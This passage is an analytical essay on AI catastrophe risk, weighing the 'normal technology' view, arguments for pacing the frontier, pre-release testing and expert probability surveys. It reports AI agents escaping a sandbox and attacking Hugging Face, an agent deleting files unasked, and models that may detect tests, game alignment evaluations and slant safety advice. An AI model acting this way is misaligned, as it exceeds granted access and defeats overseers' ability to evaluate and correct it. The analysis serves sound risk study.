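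Access to a product doesn't guarantee that people use it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on any given day. Diffusion can take longest of all. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole factory.

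Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so the speed of development matters less than most people think. They accept the main claim of premise 1, that capabilities are rising fast, and their argument works even if investment and rivalry (premises 2 and 3) keep them rising. They deny premise 6, because slow adoption leaves time to build safeguards.

### Capability without power

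They also deny premise 4, that AI systems may escape human control. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their proposal to split the vague concept of intelligence into capability and power. Capability is how well a system does its tasks, and power is its ability to change the world around it. A system could plan a war better than any general and still have no army. They argue that people get most of their power from tools, and that AI is another tool that can add to it.

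On this view, an AI system can be safe even if it has the wrong goals. A bank limits how much money a clerk can transfer alone, and the limit works whether or not the clerk is honest. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar limits on AI systems, set from outside so that a system can't remove them by improving its own design. They think this kind of control "doesn't even seem particularly hard". If they are right, the part of premise 5 about loss of control also fails, because a system without power can't cause a catastrophe.

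The argument's weakness is that a capable system may be able to gain power. OpenAI's agents got through the barrier around them, which was an outside limit. A persuasive system might also talk people into giving it power. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The study doesn't refute the prediction, since donating isn't necessarily against the donor's interests, but it makes the prediction much more doubtful.

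### Resilience instead of restriction

Slow adoption offers no protection from criminals, who don't have to wait for regulatory approval or staff training. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). They recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They reject nonproliferation, in which governments restrict what developers release to try to keep dangerous AI from people who would misuse it.

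Their main reason is that dangerous capabilities would spread despite such restrictions. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the methods for building AI are widely known, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep a dangerous capability scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then customers' access to closed ones, and perhaps research itself. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could still make all these rules ineffective, and a country that had relied on them would have no other defence.

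Resilience helps no matter where an attack comes from. Against hackers, it means finding and repairing flaws in the software that hospitals, schools and power grids use. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software large numbers of unusual inputs, have for years found more flaws than any person could. Anyone could download fuzzers, but defenders had the advantage because they had better access to the systems they were testing. To guard against biological attacks, companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests, and governments can track dangerous materials.

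Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose every restriction. They think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they call US export controls on chips a modest measure. But resilience requires many agencies, companies and legislators to act together, and Narayanan and Kapoor call governments' record on it underwhelming. Premise 6 is about the default path, and by their own account, defences against misuse may not be ready in time on that path. So they propose a better way to handle misuse but don't show that the present course is safe, and they don't refute the part of premise 5 about misuse.

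### What the adoption figures show

The data on US businesses fit the prediction of slow change. On the same Census Bureau question, about 18 percent of firms reported using AI in November 2025 and 22 percent in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok in *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). Half of all firms will use AI by early 2031 if the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, or by spring 2029 if it keeps growing by the same proportion each month.

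Firms that use AI don't always profit from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

AI helps software more than any other industry, but even there much of the gain doesn't reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but finished releases by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match. MIT Sloan described their study in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). A simple bottleneck could explain the gap between coding and releases. Suppose coding takes 36 percent of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. If the other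 work takes as long as before, a release takes 64 + 36/2.8, or about 77 percent, of the old time, so a team can finish 1.3 times as many.

OpenAI's Sam Altman, who has a product to sell, has called adoption "surprisingly slow", according to The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* (2026). *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), on the blog How to Think About Technology, describes the adoption of generative AI as so normal that it is boring.

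The share of firms using AI is a limited measure, because a company where one employee uses a chatbot every week counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI. Anthropic's revenue grew far faster than that share, so much of the growth probably came from heavier use by existing customers. Estimates of use also depend on the question asked. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12 percent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

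The data are good evidence that AI won't transform the whole economy within a year or two, but much weaker evidence against a catastrophe, because a catastrophe wouldn't have to start in a typical company.

### Dangers that need no wide adoption

The AI Futures Project thinks the most eager users matter more than the average ones. In its scenario, the important users are the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face the fewest obstacles, because they are lightly regulated and their staff are already experts.

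The Hugging Face attack began in one of these companies. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that had not been released to customers. This is the best evidence against the claim that AI does harm only when people deploy it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running tens of thousands of agents is deployment, and that ordinary security would have stopped the attack. But if running the agents counts as deployment, then deployment can follow invention within days, without the slow stages that were supposed to give people time.

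Automated research would also come before the rest of the economy changed, because an AI company can use a new model for research as soon as training ends. If the feedback loop were strong enough to sustain itself, which is uncertain, a superhuman system could exist while most firms still used no AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a system can't get past obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. However clever it is, it can't find out how patients will react to a new drug without testing the drug on some of them. They also think that AGI would have to learn from real use, so nobody could build it inside a laboratory. The AI Futures Project points out that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. Self-driving cars may have taken decades because their software learns inefficiently, and better AI could fix that. The two sides disagree mainly about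 how much real-world experience a system needs before it can do nearly everything people do, and nobody knows the answer.

In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people behind AI 2027 agree that AGI won't be a normal technology if companies build and deploy it within the next decade. They also agree that alignment is unsolved, and that rapid improvement in secret could be catastrophic. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

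The results of 2026 are mixed for them. The joint statement said AI might master nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, so this year's high scores don't count against them. But both sides expected that AI still wouldn't be discovering new science independently in early 2029, and Mother Jones reported in November 2026 that the best models were already superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics. People still choose the problems and check the results, so the prediction may still prove correct, but it looks less likely than it did a year ago.

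Narayanan and Kapoor haven't changed their position. A June essay in *At a glance*, their list of essays, argues that AI hasn't replaced software engineers and won't. In August they published *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which has the same two case studies as the Kirgis test. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI's modest estimate of its own speed-up encouraged critics who take AI seriously but doubt there will be runaway progress. These critics note that past gains came with huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue.

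### Familiar risks and familiar remedies

Two long-standing critics of environmental alarm argue in the Breakthrough Journal that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the remedies are more readily available. They claim no special knowledge of AI, but they say the agents in the Hugging Face attack used methods that human hackers have used for decades. They blame the attack on the faulty training, impossible tasks and weak barrier, and also on an almost unlimited computing budget, all of which engineers know how to change.

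The essay compares such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft until something fails, so that the version that carries passengers will be safe. It finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in products sold with reasonable safeguards. OpenAI's own analysis supports much of this, because the company found that its usual protections would have prevented or exposed the attack.

But a test flight is supposed to endanger only the people on board, and in OpenAI's test, AI agents broke into another company. Some of those agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, running without its usual safeguards. Good safeguards on products don't help much if a company runs its most capable models internally for months without them.

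The Breakthrough Journal writers also call the idea of misalignment incoherent. They observe that people call a model misaligned both when it follows instructions to make a weapon and when it ignores instructions, and that humans don't agree on what they want. This is a fair complaint about how loosely people use the word. However, OpenAI had told its agents exactly which flaw to use, and they broke into other systems instead. That is a failure of control even if humans disagree about what they want.

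The essay agrees with the trajectory argument about the scale of the danger more than its tone suggests. A 2025 study by the research organisation RAND ruled out human extinction through nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads. The essay replies that extinction is the wrong standard, since a war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be unthinkable even if some survived. It also accepts that people could use AI to do terrible damage.

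They therefore deny that premise 4 holds for products with normal safeguards, and they deny premise 6 because they think the remedies are available. They do not dispute the first three premises, and they dispute premise 5 only where it predicts extinction. Someone could accept nearly everything in the essay and still expect AI to contribute to mass death.

### Do failed predictions make new ones less believable?

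People have predicted technological disasters many times, and most haven't happened. Narayanan and Kapoor say the widespread warning that AI would soon be used to manipulate elections hasn't come true. They also discuss a 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like by Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027. They found his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but his predictions about its effects on society were mostly wrong about the direction of change, as he conceded. The trajectory argument depends on both kinds of prediction being right.

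Such failures should lower confidence by an amount that depends on how informative they are. Suppose there is an even chance that a forecaster's method is reliable. A reliable method gets social predictions right 60 percent of the time, and an unreliable one 20 percent. After two wrong predictions, the chance that the method is reliable is:

(0.5 × 0.4²) / (0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.8²) = 0.08/0.40 = 20 percent

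If a reader puts the risk of catastrophe at 30 percent when the method is reliable and 2 percent when it isn't, the two failures lower the overall estimate from 16 percent to 7.6 percent. That is a large reduction, but few people would ignore the remaining risk.

This reasoning has three problems when applied to extinction. First, no one would survive to see a correct prediction of human extinction, so everyone alive has seen only failed ones, however good the forecasters were. Second, most versions of the trajectory argument are about systems that don't exist yet, so events haven't tested them. Third, some predictions don't come true because people act on them. After warnings of computer failures in the year 2000, programmers spent years repairing software, and the failures that occurred were mostly minor.

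Poor foresight can also lead people to underestimate the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor note that most observers did not foresee the popularity of AI companions, or the delusions that some people developed after chatbots flattered and agreed with them. If nobody can predict the social effects of AI well, confident predictions are equally doubtful whether they are reassuring or alarming.

The failed-predictions argument is a reason to be less sure of premises 4, 5 and 6, which are largely forecasts about control, harm and preparation, but it doesn't directly contradict any premise. It matters less for premises 2 and 3, which rest mostly on what companies and governments already do. Kokotajlo's record even supports premise 1, since he was right about the technology.

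### Correcting mistakes as they appear

Engineers rarely make a new technology safe before anyone uses it. Aviation became much safer over the twentieth century because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers fixed the causes. Computer security improved similarly after early attacks. AI companies could do the same, perhaps faster, because they can copy a repair to every instance of a model and use other AI systems to look for faults. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) expects that if an AI system ever threatens people, they will have comparably powerful systems on their side.

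Some evidence supports this optimism. OpenAI changed how it monitors and scores its agents after the Hugging Face attack, and it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because its own tests had revealed faults. People who make the argument from correction reject premise 6 because they expect developers to improve safeguards as problems appear. They can accept the other five premises, including that an uncorrected system might cause a catastrophe.

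The first difficulty is that AI may advance so fast that by the time developers understand a fault, they are running a system that fails in a different way. OpenAI's agents had been using message boards in training since May 2026, but outside investigators didn't publish an explanation of the attack until late August. If a company is improving its models twice as fast as before, it makes as much progress during a three-month delay as it used to make in six months.

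To correct a mistake, people must also survive it and still have enough control to fix it. Suppose the first serious error has a 1 percent chance of being irreversible. The table shows how the total risk depends on how that chance changes with each further error.

| Chance that an error is irreversible | Chance of no irreversible error in the first three | Chance of at least one in the first eight |
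|---|---|---|
| Halves each time, because developers learn | 98% | 2% |
| Stays at 1 percent | 97% | 8% |
| Grows by half each time, because systems become more powerful | 95% | 41% |

Aviation resembles the first row. Crashes taught engineers a lot, and no crash could destroy the industry. People who accept the trajectory argument expect AI to resemble the last row, since each serious error would involve a more capable system than the one before. So far people have been able to recover from every known AI incident, but after only a few serious errors, that record would be likely in all three cases.

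## Is the danger in any one model or in the pace of the whole field?

Developers can learn from a mistake only if they have time to study it before a more capable system makes the next one. Some people in the industry therefore think that the main danger is the pace of the whole field, and that being careful with any one model won't remove it.

The best-known statement of this position is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter published in July by employees of frontier AI companies. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the technical or political tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. The signers asked the US government to support an international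 effort to develop those tools. Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic had made a similar appeal in June, according to Quartz (2026).

The letter has 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. On 28 July, when it had 1,134, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list and counted 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly half the people on that list worked for Anthropic, so the total is weaker evidence of agreement across the industry than it looks.

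The signers asked for the ability to slow down later, but they disagree about how much. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that people must slow to survive. Dean Ball, another signer, wants only a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's. He says most of the signers he knows agree with him, according to thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

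In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further and argued that the slowdown should begin now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. (METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled.) The second was the Hugging Face attack. He thinks a swarm of agents with the same misalignment but greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He doesn't calculate a probability.

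Anthropic's existing rules require more safeguards when one of its models reaches a set level of capability or risk. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* points out that Amodei's essay goes beyond those rules, because he wants someone to manage the pace of the whole industry.

### Why holding back one model may not be enough

In a second essay, from November, Amodei wrote that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If a company withholds a dangerous model for a year but a rival three months behind releases an equally dangerous one, the company has delayed the danger by only three months.

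In autumn 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, while Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. This shows that the field keeps advancing when one company holds back a model. Google's models may not share Astra's tendency to go beyond what it was authorised to do, though, because a rival can match a model's abilities without having the same faults.

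In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto thinks other companies will struggle to catch Anthropic and OpenAI. If he is right, those two could slow the frontier considerably by themselves. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving says that when one developer stops, others find it easier to stop too. He concludes that it is no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier company. In August, thezvi wasn't ready to agree, but was much less sure of that position than two weeks earlier.

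Open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones within months, so a developer that restricts a model with strong hacking skills mostly gives defenders a head start. That head start may shrink as the field speeds up. Suppose open-weight models are 7.5 ECI points behind the frontier. If they improve by 15 points a year, they reach today's frontier in six months. If the whole field speeds up to 30 points a year and the gap stays the same, they reach it in three months, and hospitals and banks have half as long to fix their software.

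Companies also use their models before they release them. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) stresses that the summer's cyberattacks happened during research and testing, so no safeguard on a finished product could have prevented them. This is a slight overstatement, because a small share of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of a model already on sale. Elon Musk has suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public even if research doesn't slow down. But a withheld model could still launch an attack from inside the company, as OpenAI's research model did, and help build its successor.

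Finally, institutions need time to act. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. AI can draft a law in a minute, but legislators still have to debate it, and a hospital still has to test a software update before installing it on life-support machines.

The policy analyst Samuel Hammond argues that slow human work used to leave time between models for researchers to probe the new one and for other people to adapt. He fitted a straight line to the timing of recent releases, which predicted a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027. Google's pace of four models in about five weeks is well short of that. But Hammond also suspected that most new models would be private by then, so we can't tell from public releases whether he was right.

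### Pace times lag

The safety lag is the time between the arrival of a capability and the arrival of adequate safeguards for it. If the lag is constant, the distance between what the best models can do and what people have safeguards for is roughly:

gap = pace × safety lag

If capabilities rise 15 ECI points a year and safeguards lag 12 months behind, the gap between them is 15 points, nearly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. People would be living with a model like Astra while their safeguards were adequate only for one like GPT-5. If the pace doubled, the lag would have to fall by half to keep the gap the same.

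| Pace (points a year) | Gap with a 6-month lag | 12-month lag | 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7.5 | 15 | 30 |
| 30 | 15 | 30 | 60 |

Nobody has measured the lag, so 12 months is an assumption. The doubling is also uncertain for the field as a whole. The scores of released models rose 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and Astra, or about 16 points a year, so they don't yet show that doubling.

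The formula doesn't account for how dangerous an ability is, because ECI points measure only ability. A 30-point gap among weak models might be harmless, while a 5-point gap might be disastrous if it included the ability to design a pandemic virus. The formula also leaves out how the lag varies by danger. A company can block a new type of hacking request within days, but building a vaccine factory takes years.

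The lag can also shrink, because AI may speed up safety research. Suppose a 12-month lag consists of six months of research and six months in which institutions put the results into practice. If AI doubles the speed of all research, the safety research takes three months and the total lag is nine. At 30 points a year, the gap is then 22.5 points. This is still larger than the gap at the old pace, because AI didn't speed up the institutions.

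The formula also assumes that nobody starts on a safeguard before the capability arrives. In reality people often get some warning. Suppose defenders see a dangerous capability coming when the best model is still 10 points short of it, and they need 12 months to prepare:

| Pace (points a year) | Warning before the capability arrives | Time without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 months | none |
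| 15 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 30 | 4 months | 8 months |

Advance warning gives a better argument for slowing down than the simple formula does. If the 12-month lag starts only when a capability arrives, people are exposed to that capability for 12 months at any pace, although a faster pace exposes them to more such capabilities at once. If people get a warning and act on it before the capability arrives, a slower pace shortens the exposure and can eliminate it.

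### How small risks add up

Suppose every new frontier model has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a disaster, independent of all the others. The chance that 20 releases cause at least one disaster is:

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5 percent

If each release carried an independent 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 18 percent for 40 releases and would pass 50 percent at 139. A regulator who accepted any model with a risk below 1 percent would approve all of them. To keep the total for 20 releases below 1 percent, the regulator would have to limit each to about 0.05 percent. If several companies were releasing models, each would see only its own share of the total.

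This calculation doesn't by itself show that the field should slow down. If companies make the same 20 releases over four years instead of two, the total risk is still 9.5 percent. It falls only if companies skip some releases or use the time to make each one safer. If the extra time halves the risk of each release, the total drops to 4.9 percent. Skipping releases could backfire if each remaining model is a bigger jump from the one before and harder to prepare for.

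The risks of different releases probably aren't independent, because companies train their models in similar ways. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that present methods have a hidden flaw that gives each release a 10 percent chance of disaster, and that without the flaw every release is harmless. The average risk per release is 0.5 percent, but the total risk over 20 releases is about 4.4 percent, compared with 9.5 percent if the risks were independent. Unlike with independent risks, each safe release also lowers the estimated risk of the next one, because it makes the flaw less likely.

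In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and guard their models, and that good choices can make it very small. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a 0.5 percent risk as a fixed property of AI. But even a careful company must keep the risk from each model low enough that the total stays acceptable over many models, and how many there are depends on the pace of the whole field.

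### What tests of single models catch and miss

Most safety policies require companies to test models one at a time and to apply safeguards, or halt, if one crosses a threshold. In a letter that thezvi reproduces, Senator Bernie Sanders reminded three companies of such promises. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause if it could no longer follow its own safety procedures. In 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model with critical risks that it couldn't reduce, and OpenAI promised to halt at its critical threshold until it had strong safeguards. Sanders told them it was time to keep those promises. Anthropic had dropped its pledge by then, and OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra but didn't accept a long pause.

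These policies do catch some dangers. OpenAI's tests found GPT-6.1 Astra's faults before customers could use it, and its threshold for hacking led it to restrict the full abilities of GPT-6 Astra. A test is the most direct way to learn whether a particular model will help someone make a pathogen. Slowing the field wouldn't answer that question. But tests before release miss at least four things:

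- **Harm during development.** A test before release comes too late if the model has already attacked someone from inside the company.
- **Groups of agents.** One agent may behave well alone but join an attack when hundreds of others are taking part.
- **Effects on pace.** A model can pass every safety test and still help its developer to build a more dangerous successor sooner.
- **The total risk.** Each model may fall below the limit while the risk from all of them together is unacceptable.

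Tests also go out of date, as METR's time-horizon tasks did, and designing harder ones takes time. When models improve faster, testers have to replace their tests more often or rely on old ones that no longer measure much.

Better rules could fix part of this. Amodei wants companies to assess a model when they start training it and again when they start using it internally, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He would also let regulators block models above capability thresholds unless their safety had improved as much as their capabilities, though he proposes no numbers. That would make tests of single models a way to control the pace of the whole field. Alaga and Schuett had already proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers should pause too.

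Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think regulating models case by case is bound to fail, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. They warn that companies would continue dangerously with official approval, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Their criticism also applies to pacing, because a rule that lets capabilities advance whenever safety has kept up works only if someone can tell whether it has. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that required risk reports would be hard for a company to game.

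### Harm from particular models and set-ups

Some harm has little to do with the pace of the field. *The model may not be your biggest risk* (Lorica, 2026) argues that a mediocre model with broad access can be more dangerous than a stronger one in a well-sealed environment. Lorica mentions an agent that reportedly deleted users' files without being asked, and a coding tool that uploaded entire codebases without clear consent. Both problems would remain even if nobody trained another model. He recommends ordinary precautions, such as giving each agent only the permissions its task needs and having a person approve anything irreversible.

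*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, 2026) accepts that some restrictions are necessary but argues that they should target specific, measurable risks. Broad restrictions based on hypothetical dangers would delay useful products as well as harmful ones. A rule about the pace of the whole field is about as broad as a restriction can be, so its supporters need stronger evidence than someone who wants to limit what one agent can access.

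These objections are a good reason to keep tests, access limits and security even if the field slows down, but they are a weaker argument against slowing it. In the formula, Lorica's controls shorten the lag, but the gap depends on both terms. The controls also depend on people knowing what an agent might do with its access. OpenAI thought its barrier was adequate until its agents found a way through. A company that gets a more capable model every few months has to keep asking whether its old barriers still hold.

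### Would one superintelligence be enough?

MIRI thinks a single superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, no matter how slowly developers reached it. It believes no adequate safeguard for such a system will arrive while developers keep using those methods, so the lag in the formula never ends. If superintelligence is 30 ECI points away, the disaster comes in two years at 15 points a year, or in four years at half that pace. The two extra years save lives in the long run only if people use them to agree to stop or to find a very different method.

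Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, or how he would notice if he were wrong. This is a gap in the case for pacing, because the argument that safety needs more time depends on safety being achievable in the time available, and neither the letter nor the idea of a lag provides evidence that it is.

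An OpenAI researcher with more than fifteen years in the field makes a different objection in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*. The researcher welcomes outside oversight and coordination but thinks pacing alone won't limit the long-term risk. The researcher argues that models now understand their situation so well that it is becoming impossible to test how they behave when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Developers will keep training models to seem aligned, scores on alignment tests will rise as they have on other benchmarks, and models will argue persuasively that people can trust them with power. The researcher suspects that good behaviour may not count as evidence of alignment in models more capable than today's.

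Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a safe model passes a test 95 percent of the time. If an unsafe model passes only 20 percent of the time, a pass raises the probability that the model is safe from 50 to 83 percent. If an unsafe model recognises the test and passes 90 percent of the time, a pass raises that probability only to 51 percent. Developers could then run such tests for another year, see many passes, and learn almost nothing about whether their models are safe.

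The researcher also fears that models may already be close to slanting the advice they give about alignment. This would undermine the hope that AI will shorten the lag by doing safety research. People could still check some of that advice, but the researcher warns that human researchers are losing the ability and the will to take responsibility for work that models do.

The objection is strongest against tests of behaviour and weaker against methods that look for intentions more directly, such as reading a model's written reasoning or studying its internal workings. Developers could also train a model in ways that make those methods unreliable, however. And if good behaviour from future models can't count as evidence of safety, almost nothing they do could show that the researcher is wrong. The researcher answers that current models have already provided strong evidence of unintended goals.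 The rogue swarms, for example, behaved in ways nobody would have predicted even from a full list of OpenAI's mistakes, including sacrificing themselves for the group.

Amodei agrees that current models are worth studying and calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If the researcher is right that later models will be harder to learn from, that is a reason to spend longer at the present level before moving on, which is a form of pacing. It is also a reason to set a limit on capability, because slowing down alone would only delay untestable models.

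### What the time is for

Slower progress helps only if people use the time. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists how he would use extra time now: more careful operations, alignment, the study of what happens inside models, and more testing. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the letter, would add experienced independent auditors and better defences against pandemics.

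A company could choose to train more slowly and spend the time improving its products. According to Diario TI, Anthropic says it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Nobody has shown how much this work has shortened the lag.

It is also hard to tell whether the field has slowed down. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that nobody has built a way to measure the pace of self-improvement, since a data centre training a model's successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Even from inside Anthropic, METR got estimates of the pace that varied widely with the method. In Das's *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (2026), the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie says that people who think they can control the speed are "just deluding themselves", and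 that he isn't sure there would be much virtue in controlling it.

### A rebuttal or another version of the argument?

People who worry about pace accept most of the trajectory argument, including that capabilities are rising fast and that competition keeps companies and countries from slowing down alone. They mainly add an explanation of premise 6. They argue that safeguards won't be ready in time because the field advances faster than researchers, companies and governments can respond, and that better behaviour by any one company changes that only a little. The pace position is therefore a version of the trajectory argument with a different remedy. It doesn't require a catastrophe to be more likely than not, and the signers of the letter claim only "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun control.

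Evidence that the field is already slowing down enough on the default path would rebut the argument. Pachocki wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In an essay on its website, OpenAI says it will hold off on further scaling on its own when necessary, but it also calls for broader interventions. Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. But both companies kept releasing frontier models after September, as the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. A six-week delay at one company is a small change for a field that has been gaining about 15 points a year.

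The pace position contradicts the strongest version of the trajectory argument, which holds that nobody can build superintelligence safely with anything like present methods. Slowing down could prevent a catastrophe if adequate safeguards for superintelligence are a few years of work away, but it would only postpone one if researchers can't develop those safeguards by present methods at all. The choice between slowing down and stopping therefore depends mostly on how hard alignment is, which can't be determined by measuring the pace of development.

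## How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

Nobody can yet measure how hard alignment will be, so every figure for the probability of a catastrophe is a judgement. AI researchers who answer surveys typically say 5 to 10 percent. Individual answers range from practically zero to near certainty, and they often refer to different events, periods and conditions.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The Berkeley research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the general question was how likely AI is to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no deadline, and it also covers a future in which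 people survive but are not in control.

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. The figures below for that survey come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | about 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Took part | 2,778 (15%) | 2,052 (10%), of whom 1,580 were eligible |
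| Median answer to the general question | 5% | 10% |
| Mean answer | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of answers in 2023 ranged from 0 to 70 percent. In 2024, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

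The doubling of the median overstates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when slightly more than half of them say 10 or more. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report in the journal version of the 2023 paper that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, had already given at least 10 percent. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

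The results also depend on wording. AI Impacts gives different versions of the question to randomly chosen groups. In 2023, one version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI, and its median was 10 percent, twice that of the general question. The two medians are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), an earlier survey of 296 researchers by another team, found a median of 2 percent for an "extremely bad" outcome from highly capable AI.

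### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also surveys superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. In a 2022 tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various dangers spent months debating and revising their estimates. The superforecasters' median chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, while the AI experts' was 3 percent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were about 2 and 12 percent. Some participants put the chance of extinction at less than one in a million and others at more than a third.

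The debate hardly narrowed the gap. FRI later had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't discuss their reasons for weeks. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20 percent, and the other group's was about 0.1 percent. Both groups had heard the arguments, so not knowing the other side's case can't explain much of the difference.

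In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its current panels about AI killing a tenth of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of an article on this work, concludes that AI probably won't kill everyone but that the odds are still worryingly high. FRI also asks about less extreme events. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts give a roughly 25 percent chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Forecasts like this are easier to learn from because people will be able to check them.

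### Individual estimates

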